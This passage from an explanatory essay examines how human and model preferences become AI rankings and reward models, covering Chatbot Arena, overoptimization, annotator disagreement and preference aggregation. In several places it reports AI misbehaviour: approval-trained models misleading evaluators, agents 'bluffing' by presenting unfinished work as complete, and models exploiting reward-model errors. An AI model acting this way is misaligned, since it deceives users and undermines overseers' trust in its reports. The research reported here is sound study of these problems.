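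The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the result. The time limits might, because three minutes is very little time to check a claim against a passage of that length, and someone with an afternoon would presumably catch more. The models, with 7 billion parameters, were also small even for 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems. The study does establish that approval and accuracy can diverge under ordinary training, even when nobody asks the model to mislead.

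### A leaderboard decided by voters

Arena, the company behind the site Chatbot Arena (also known as LMArena), is the nearest thing AI has to a chess federation. Visitors compare two models and learn which ones they were only after voting. They have cast more than 82 million votes, by the company's count (Arena, 2026). Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, and its *FAQ* likens them to Elo ratings. LMArena's published software, *Arena-Rank*, includes examples that rate basketball teams and players of the video game Super Smash Bros.

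The rules of basketball determine who won a game, but on Arena visitors choose the winner, and they may not know the answers to the questions they ask.

Arena's founders saw part of the problem early. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when many users' experience suggested otherwise. It added terms for style to the Bradley–Terry equation. With length alone, the equation becomes

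log-odds that A wins = s(A) − s(B) + g × (relative difference in length),

where g is a weight estimated from the votes. The relative difference is the gap in length divided by the two lengths added together, and then put on a standard scale. Before that last step, 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, and 520 against 500 gives only 0.02.

Length mattered far more than formatting, with a weight of 0.249 against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. For two otherwise equal models, a length advantage of one standard deviation would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. Adjusting for all four features changed some models' ranks substantially.

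| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Statisticians use this method to correct for White's advantage in chess, but it is less reliable here because the length of a model's answers is part of how it responds, whereas the pairing system decides who plays White. If good models tend to write longer answers because they explain their reasoning, the equation will count some of their merit as an effect of length. LMSYS acknowledged this and said that separating the two would require randomised trials.

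The adjustment also covers only the features somebody has thought to include. Arena later added emojis and tone to it, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking after this change, while the drier Claude 3.7 rose. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more corrections in May 2026, for votes in battles that interrupt an ordinary chat. Voters had favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to.

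### The best of 27 tries

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) also criticizes Arena for letting companies test unreleased models under code names and publish a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

The statistical objection is that every rating contains some luck, and the highest of many ratings probably contains more good luck than most. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and got scores of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. In their simulations, testing 20 variants gained about 50 points according to the body of the paper, but a summary box gives about 100 points from testing 10.

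Arena replied that the simulations used an arbitrary spread of scores, that the two identical entries had overlapping margins of error, and that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would add only about 11 points. A rough calculation supports the last point. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high on average. New votes after release would reduce that error. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of models tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets every company test several variants.

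Private testing also lets a company choose the version that voters prefer. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of one model, both serious candidates for release, and these scored 1097 and 1059. The margins of error were wide, but if much of that gap was real, a company that picks the first version keeps its lead however many new votes come in. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models, which is true if "best" means most popular with Arena's voters. The programmer Simon Willison thought Arena's first public replies left out the most interesting point, that the arrangement gives companies an incentive to game the system.

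Developers can also train models on votes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond. That's fair, but we still don't know whether the same training would also have raised the model's win rate with human voters.

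### From votes to finished work

In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking that doesn't use paired comparisons at all. Agent Arena covers models that carry out tasks with tools, such as writing software or searching the web, and saw 160,480 tasks in one week. Arena assigns models to sessions at random and compares what happens. The first version averaged five measures:

- whether the user clicked to approve or disapprove of the result
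- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint
- whether the model acted on corrections
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to call a tool that doesn't exist

The last two come closer to an outside criterion than any vote, because a command either runs or produces an error. The first, which Arena calls "confirmed success", is still the user's opinion. Arena reports that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user deceived by this would presumably click "approve".

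Even the more objective measures needed judgment. By October, Arena had found that its rules for failed commands sometimes counted a correct test or an empty search as a mistake. It now has a language model decide which failures were the agent's fault. It also changed how it measures a model's response to corrections, because the old method gave no credit to a model that got things right the first time. That month it also added an Alignment Index, which covers failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims of completion.

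### Does one scale fit?

If responses had a single strength, judgments of them shouldn't form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. But they might if a judge cares equally about accuracy, clarity and brevity, and picks whichever response is better on two of the three.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
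| C | worst | best | middle |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. The judge has applied the same rule each time and made no mistakes.

Training data can rarely reveal such a circle, because most responses appear in only one comparison. When Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank several responses at once, they ruled circles out, since a ranking can't be circular.

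Automated judges are easier to test because they can compare every pair of responses. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested them on a benchmark that ranks models by how often they beat one fixed baseline model. They found circular preferences, and the ranking changed when they changed the baseline. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the ranking's correlation with Arena's only from 0.950 to 0.964, so the circular preferences had little effect on the overall order of the models. Some of these preferences may also come from the order in which the responses are shown. A judge that always picks the first response will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if the pairs are shown in those orders.

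Arena's figures on tone provide a small check of whether the odds multiply among human voters. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. If the odds multiply, neutral answers should beat negative ones 67% of the time. Very negative answers, which people like when they have asked a chatbot to insult them, beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65%, which implies that neutral should beat negative 61% of the time. The two forecasts are fairly close, as they should be if one number per tone is a decent summary. But these figures are averages over many prompts, and a request for an insult calls for a different tone from a request for tax advice.

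The mix of prompts is probably a bigger problem than circular preferences. In LMSYS's 2024 figures, before any adjustment for style, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked sixth overall and second on hard prompts. A model's rating can therefore change when visitors ask different things, even if the model stays the same, just as adding a Scissors player changed Rock's rating. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from interrupted chats, which involve longer and harder prompts and more coding, and it warned that scores might shift slightly. Singh and colleagues report that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, so those models' ratings are based on old opponents and prompts.

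### Training against the score

Stiennon and colleagues used human judges to measure what happens when training favours responses that the reward model overrates. They trained summarisation models to move increasingly far from their starting point to get a higher predicted score. Annotators liked the summaries better at first. After a point they liked them less, although the predicted score kept rising, and eventually higher predicted scores went with worse summaries.

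Tracing the whole curve with human judges would be expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked how the large one scored the results.

They measured drift by d, the square root of the average value of log(p / p₀), where p and p₀ are the new and the original model's probabilities for a response. One simple way to optimise is to generate n responses and keep the one with the highest score. For that method, the large model's score followed

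gain = d × (α − β × d),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

gain = d × (α − β × log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to each case. α gives the early benefit and β the rate at which the small model's mistakes eat into it.

With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the first formula gives a gain of 0.8 when d is 1, a peak of 1.25 when d is 2.5, and 0.8 again when d is 4. Reaching the peak would mean picking the highest-scoring of about 1,400 responses. Picking from more would make the chosen response worse on average, while its score from the small model kept rising. Bigger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, so developers can improve responses further before they start to get worse.

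In this experiment the judge was right by definition, so the curves show only how far a network's scores can differ from those of the judge it imitates. Wen and colleagues measured how far human judgments differ from the truth, and in their study approval was still rising. A developer who used human votes to check for the downturn that Gao, Schulman and Hilton describe could see approval rising and not notice that the judges were making mistakes.

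### Answers that can be checked

The strength reading fits much better when responses can be checked against an outside criterion. A mathematics problem may have a known answer, and running a program can show whether it works. An annotator who prefers a wrong answer because it comes with a friendly explanation has made a mistake.

Developers increasingly use such checks as the reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by comparing its final answers in mathematics with the correct ones and running its code against tests (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The company avoided reward models for these tasks because a language model can learn to exploit their mistakes in long training. R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. For general requests, where no such check exists, DeepSeek still used reward models trained on preferences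 when it made the full R1.

Wen and colleagues ran the same comparison within one study. When they rewarded their models for being correct rather than for seeming correct, accuracy improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward, not the training method, caused the problem.

An automatic check can still be too weak. In their main experiment, a program earned the reward by passing two tests. To imitate the students, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, they chose the two easiest from a full set that averaged 34 per problem, and the trained model learned to pass easy tests. Similarly, a correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

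The case for reading scores as strength is strongest when answers can be checked, but checking also makes paired comparisons largely unnecessary, just as a balance removes the need to ask volunteers which of two weights is heavier. Comparisons become useful again when two programs both work but one is easier to maintain, because checking that they work doesn't show which one that is.

### Experts and corrections

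When responses can't be checked automatically, developers can use better judges. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to assess 30 pieces of legal work, such as summaries of court orders and revisions of contract clauses. To create a known order of quality, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write each piece at three levels, instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate on six criteria, including precision and depth of analysis.

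The lawyers preferred the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons. When they marked the work against a detailed checklist, the higher level got the better mark only 54.2% of the time (counting ties as half), and marking took more than twice as long. Comparisons did better here than in Benton and Gallacher's study of school essays. One lawyer's choice between two levels matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time.

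But the better pieces were also longer, so the researchers had the weaker pieces rewritten to be longer than the better ones and brought lawyers back for 300 more comparisons. Assuming that length helps a piece as much as shortness hurts it, about 66% of the lawyers' original preference for the better work was associated with its length. On that assumption, they must have chosen the weaker piece somewhat more often than the better one when the weaker piece was longer. In law, length may come from covering the exceptions a client needs to know about, and Yang and colleagues avoid calling the whole effect a bias. But lawyers with years of practice evidently still respond to length.

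Real-world outcomes are hard to use as a check on judgments of quality. One could ask lawyers which of two briefs won its case, but a strong brief can lose on bad facts, and a lawyer who picks winners well might only be recognizing strong cases rather than strong briefs.

The remaining option is to correct for known biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave reward models extra training pairs in which the padded, flattering or vague version lost. The average gap between how often models and people chose that version fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0, and the models' performance on a standard benchmark held up. The correction is useful but limited, since the models still disagreed with human majorities on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%.

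Correcting for length bias can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models whose developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long responses. Some of these models now preferred short wrong answers to correct ones. The researchers could recognize this overcorrection because their questions had known answers. They would have had no way to tell how long is too long for a condolence letter or a business plan.

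## Where does the comparison with taste fail for language-model responses?

A shopper choosing coffee has more at stake than an annotator choosing between two responses, even when the annotator's choice looks like a matter of taste. The shopper spends her own money and has to drink what she picks. An annotator comparing a long condolence letter with a short one, where no length is correct, will neither send nor receive the letter and earns the same whichever they choose. Annotators also usually work from somebody else's idea of a good answer.

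### Choosing for somebody else

*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reproduces its instructions for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers, who were paid one cent per comparison, had to "decide which answer is more aligned with the following user preference vector". The vector in the example gave equal weight to helpfulness and suitable length. A worker who disliked long answers had to set that dislike aside and choose for an imaginary user.

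Commercial raters can also be asked to choose by guidelines. A newspaper report reposted by Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, describes a worker on Google's Gemini who saw two responses to a prompt, chose the one that "aligned best with the guidelines", and rated it for any violations of them.

Developers also choose and train their annotators. Ziegler and colleagues judged about 100 comparisons themselves and gave them to their labeling company as examples. Ouyang and colleagues gave applicants a screening test and kept those who did well. They also set rules in advance for some conflicts. In the training data, helpfulness to the user took priority when the user asked for something potentially harmful.

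An annotator can also do the job badly, whereas a shopper who buys an unusual coffee has made no error and still belongs in the sales figures. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons, excludes annotators whose work was considered poor, along with comparisons on which annotators disagreed strongly.

Some projects do ask for personal taste. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants to choose the answer they would prefer to receive, and the instructions didn't present more personalised answers as better. The researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgments, for reasons such as failed attention checks. Excluding those judgments is compatible with measuring taste, because someone who isn't reading the answers isn't expressing a preference between them.

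Annotators' choices can depend as much on what they are looking for as on who they are. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used Anthropic's public comparisons, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each set and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, the model trained on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the combined model for 25.1%. Because the annotators had answered two different questions, the conflict in the combined data does not show that their tastes differed on whether to help with harmful requests.

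### Rubrics and facts

A rubric takes the judgment further from personal taste by replacing "Which answer is better?" with a list of specific criteria. An annotator might check separately whether an answer names the right treaty and whether it gives the date. Written principles, such as those in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, do something similar for broader qualities like honesty. An annotator who ignores the rubric is mistaken in the same sense as a judge in Hevner's handwriting study who rewarded uneven slant. However, the rubric itself may reflect its writer's tastes.

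Other comparisons depend on facts, regardless of the instructions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe a user who asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, a number whose powers produce every member of the group. One response recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who sincerely prefers that response because it sounds confident is still wrong.

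A rater needs some mathematics to spot the error. Google used to tell Gemini's raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the company then told its contractor GlobalLogic that raters should no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. A rater who has to choose between two proofs but can follow neither is guessing, and the guess is used to train the reward model in the same way as any other choice.

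### How often annotators agree

Two people who toss coins to choose between responses will agree half the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 0 for the coin-tossers and 1 for people who always agree.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two other recent studies used rubrics. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), reviewers checked models' answers to Brazilian university entrance exam questions against specific criteria, and in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators decided whether a response contained a particular violation. The table also includes the annotators who compared responses for Ouyang and colleagues in 2022.

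| Question | Agreement between people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does this exam answer meet this criterion? | 94.5% | 0.82 |
| Does this response commit this violation? | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| Which research report is better? | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| Which response is better? (2022, annotators who supplied training data) | 72.6% | – |
| Which response is better? (2022, a separate group) | 77.3% | – |

In the two rubric studies, which are small (200 and 90 pairs of judgments), people agreed much more often about whether a response met a stated criterion than about which response was better overall. Annotators have agreed with researchers on overall quality about as often as with each other, from about 63% of the time in Anthropic's 2022 project to 77% in OpenAI's work on summaries.

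Among the experts who compared research reports, agreement varied less by subject than one might expect. Kappa was highest for law, at 0.50, and lowest for the arts, at 0.35. With chance agreement at 50%, two experts agreed about 75% of the time on law and 67% on the arts.

Some published agreement figures are higher because the researchers removed disagreement first. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a kappa of up to 0.89, with partial credit for near misses, and attributes it partly to filtering out annotators and comparisons. Zhang and colleagues put back the disputed comparisons that had been left out of the public version of HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset. They got 0.39 on the same kind of measure, and 0.27 for another dataset, MultiPref. The datasets differ in other ways too, but a figure calculated after removing disputed comparisons doesn't measure how often people disagree.

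People also change their own answers. When ten participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they preferred the same response 68% of the time, and only 59% of the time if their first preference had been slight. Suppose each person has a usual choice for every pair and makes it 80% of the time. They will then repeat their first choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and two people with identical usual choices will also agree 68% of the time. Annotators could therefore disagree on 30% of comparisons without differing in taste, so a disagreement rate alone is not evidence of different tastes. Ten people judging how a chatbot should use its memories of them are too few to show how much noise other datasets contain.

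### Why annotators disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data (such as ambiguous text), the task (such as unclear instructions) and the annotators (including their preferences and errors). *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a choice as an error only if the annotator made it for an invalid reason, such as carelessness or a misread instruction, whereas genuine variation would remain even if everyone were careful.

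Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much of each there is. Annotators had clearly conflicting preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
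| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asks whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and one response is 356 words long and the other is 53. In another, a user asks for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One response lists some, and the other says there aren't any.

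Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the responses. When one answer has 356 words and the other has 53, annotators may still have disagreed for a reason other than length. Some annotators might also have chosen differently a week later. To test the categories of disagreement, three of the researchers labelled the same 100 pairs, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6.

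When a prompt is ambiguous, disagreements between annotators are hard to classify as taste or error. One user wrote only "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response described itself in character, and the other displayed only a command prompt. Two annotators with the same tastes might choose differently because they guessed differently about what the user wanted. The user knew, so one guess may have been wrong, but the dataset doesn't record what the user wanted.

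Standard reward models mostly miss disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that the models scored one response well above the other on disputed pairs, much as they did on pairs where annotators agreed. This happened even when the training data included every annotator's choice instead of just the majority's. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* points out that major public preference datasets have either one annotator per comparison or a single consensus label. Many developers therefore couldn't check for the problem.

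### Sixty raters and forty

Suppose 100 raters have stable but different tastes. A user asks whether to take a job abroad. Response A gives a firm recommendation, B sets out both sides, and C is B with one clumsy sentence added. Sixty raters like firm advice and rank the responses A, B, C. The other forty prefer to make up their own minds and rank them B, C, A.

If every rater compares every pair, A wins 120 comparisons, B wins 140 and C wins 40. B gets the highest Bradley–Terry score because total wins determine the order of the scores. With C's score set to zero, A scores 1.24 and B scores 1.55.

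| Pairing | Raters' choices | Bradley–Terry forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

Response A beats each of the other responses by 60 to 40, but the reward model ranks it second. This is because the model ranks responses by their average win rate, or Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that an unrestricted reward model combines different people's preferences in this way.

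One can defend B as a compromise because nobody ranks it last, while forty raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours responses that many people find acceptable, though critics say this rewards blandness.

But B scores higher than A here only because C was included. Without C, A wins 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. C is a worse copy of B and adds nothing to the choice except another response for B to beat. Including it can greatly change a trained model. If the starting model is equally likely to give each response and the penalty setting β is 0.1, the optimal trained model gives B 95% of the time. If the developer had never sampled C, the model would give A 98% of the time.

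Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but using it requires choosing how to measure closeness.

How a developer prepares the data can also change which response comes first. Before fitting the model, many developers replace the raters' choices for each pair with the majority's choice. The fitted model then ranks each response by the number of pairs it wins, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. A wins two, B one and C none, so A comes first.

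Raters who understood the system could try to change the winner by misreporting their preferences. If 21 of the 60 pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 119 and A would win. A shopper has no such incentive, because she would have to take home the coffee she pretended to prefer.

### What comparisons leave out

The comparisons also don't record how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for university, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users are richer, and reading about the grant lowers each richer student's satisfaction by 1 point and raises each poorer student's by 20. Mentioning the grant would then raise average satisfaction by 3.2 points,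 but a response that mentions it would lose the comparison 80 to 20.

They prove that no method can always rank responses by average satisfaction using comparisons alone. Comparisons are enough if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, as the simplest random utility models assume. Opinions about the Pell Grant break that assumption because they vary far more than opinions about, say, application deadlines. But giving strong feelings more weight isn't always better. They point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

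If all three responses were on offer, an economist forecasting demand would predict 60% for A, 40% for B and nothing for C, without having to choose between A and B. A café facing the same split over coffee could stock both. McFadden could predict that about 6% of commuters would take BART without having to choose how the other 94% should get to work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes economics as an "inference culture", which tries to understand the world, and reinforcement learning as a "control culture", which has to act in it.

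A language model has to give each user an answer, but a reward model provides only one ranking for each prompt. If 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, developers could train the language model to give the answers in those proportions, but each user would get one at random. On average, 48% of users would get the answer they didn't prefer, compared with 40% if everyone got A. A café avoids this problem because its customers know which coffee they like and order it.

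### When everyone agrees and still loses

If every rater prefers one response to another, the Borda count gives the preferred response a higher score. Economists call this requirement Pareto optimality. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model can fail even this requirement when its scores are a weighted sum of fixed features.

In an example based on their proof, responses differ in two features, detail and warmth. Three-quarters of the raters want as much of both as possible and judge a response by the sum of the two. The rest want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth.

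| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The developer trains the reward model on A, B and C. The larger group ranks them A, B, C and the smaller group ranks them C, B, A, so every pair splits 75 to 25. The best-fitting scores are therefore evenly spaced. A has one more point of detail than B, while B has one more point of both detail and warmth than C. The scores can be evenly spaced only if warmth has zero weight, so the model rewards only detail.

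The larger group prefers D to C because D's total is 2.1 and C's is 2. The smaller group also prefers D, because it has less detail. Every rater would therefore choose D over C, but the reward model scores D lower.

Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the unanimous comparison is in the training data. They also show that such models can fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires the scores to follow the majority's choices whenever those choices form a ranking the model can represent. The example with sixty and forty raters violates this requirement even when the scores are unrestricted. Ge and colleagues propose a method that meets both requirements, provided each rater's preferences follow their own weighted sum of the same features.

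Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that more flexible models can also give a lower score to the response everyone prefers. Their result covers polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width, with limits on the size of their weights. The proofs show that such failures are possible but not how common they are, so a real reward model, which learns its own features, might still avoid the problem.

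Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, used real data that recorded each annotator's choices to look for unanimous or majority preferences that the scores contradicted. Their alternative fitting method produced about 16% fewer of these contradictions in total than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit using the same features. This modest improvement suggests that fixed features can't easily represent everything a majority wants.

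### Modelling the disagreement

One way to address these problems is to use more than one scale. In the mixture models that Fang and colleagues describe, the population contains several hidden groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. A mixture of two groups could reproduce all three percentages in the job-abroad example almost exactly. But 100 raters who each wavered between the two groups' rankings could produce the same percentages.

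More data from each rater would help test whether the groups are real. If they are, everyone who prefers B to A also prefers C to A. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater can reveal the mix of preferences in a population, whereas one comparison per rater can't distinguish indifference from an even split between strong opposing views.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data, such as who was judging or what they were looking for, affects the choice. When the researchers judged responses by the bottom 1% of the range, one of these models scored the harmful answer higher for 13.4% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with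 the ordinary model's 68.2%. Zhang and colleagues also predicted ranges, and their models were considerably better than ordinary ones at telling pairs that people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Neither method determines which side of a dispute the language model should take.

Nash learning drops the scores and is meant to find a model whose responses win at least half of their comparisons against any rival's. In the job-abroad example, that model would always give A, even to the forty raters who like it least. Halpern and colleagues explain that Nash learning still has roughly the best worst-case guarantee of average satisfaction among methods that get one anonymous comparison from each annotator.

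Personalisation is the closest equivalent to the café with two coffees. The system learns from a few choices whether a user likes firm advice, then gives that user A or B. This would suit many of the disagreements about length and format that Zhang and colleagues found. It also risks reinforcing what users already believe, and it can't settle disputes about requests that affect other people. For example, a user's taste doesn't justify helping them harass a neighbour.

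### Are preferences the wrong target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues think that better ways of combining preferences would still aim at the wrong thing. They argue that annotators usually make "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, such as how well a response follows the user's instructions, rather than reporting what they would want as users. In the same way, someone who hates horror films can still judge which of two is better made.

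On this view, an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its role, and annotators' choices are only evidence of what those standards require. The standards for a general-purpose assistant would include respecting the user's values, admitting uncertainty about them and refusing to harm others. Everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate these standards.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using preferences as the target, partly because a single score assumes that people can weigh all their values against each other. They accept that assumption for groceries or travel plans, but someone choosing between a career and a family may think that neither is better and that the two aren't equally good. Preferences also change, sometimes because of addiction or oppression, and a system that aims to satisfy them might learn to change them.

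Their other objection concerns pooling people's judgments. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that can write out copyrighted stories. A developer who wants to satisfy users now can count those votes, but one deciding what the model ought to do might give copyright holders a veto. If most annotators don't notice a kind of discrimination, a majority vote will train the model to miss it too, so the developer might give more weight to the people that discrimination affects.

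The view that annotators apply a standard explains labelling guidelines better than the comparison with consumers does, because it is reasonable to train people to apply a standard and to correct those who misapply it. This view also partly restores the reading of scores as strength, since responses can be judged against the agreed standard, as essays are against an exam's mark scheme.

Taste still matters, however, because a good assistant tries to give users what they want. No standard for assistants can determine whether the person buying a necklace would rather read 53 words or 356. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system must still learn each user's preferences, but treat this as separate from learning how to assist.

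People disagree about standards too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree more easily on norms than on a ranking of every possible outcome, and they would let people use differently aligned systems when this has no downside for anyone else. Agreement does seem easier on broad norms such as honesty, but this is less clear for the question about disciplining a pet, where people could defend either response as following a norm against causing harm.

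Written principles can also conflict, and then someone has to combine them. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter, so that one voter prefers the more helpful response and another the less toxic one. As in the example with detail and warmth, a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another can then get the higher score. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that under idealised conditions, in which the training comparisons cover every combination of differences evenly, a reward model based on a weighted sum of features will give the higher score to a response that every principle favours. Developers could get closer to these conditions by choosing which responses to compare, but they would still have to decide how to weigh helpfulness against toxicity when the more helpful response is also the more toxic one.
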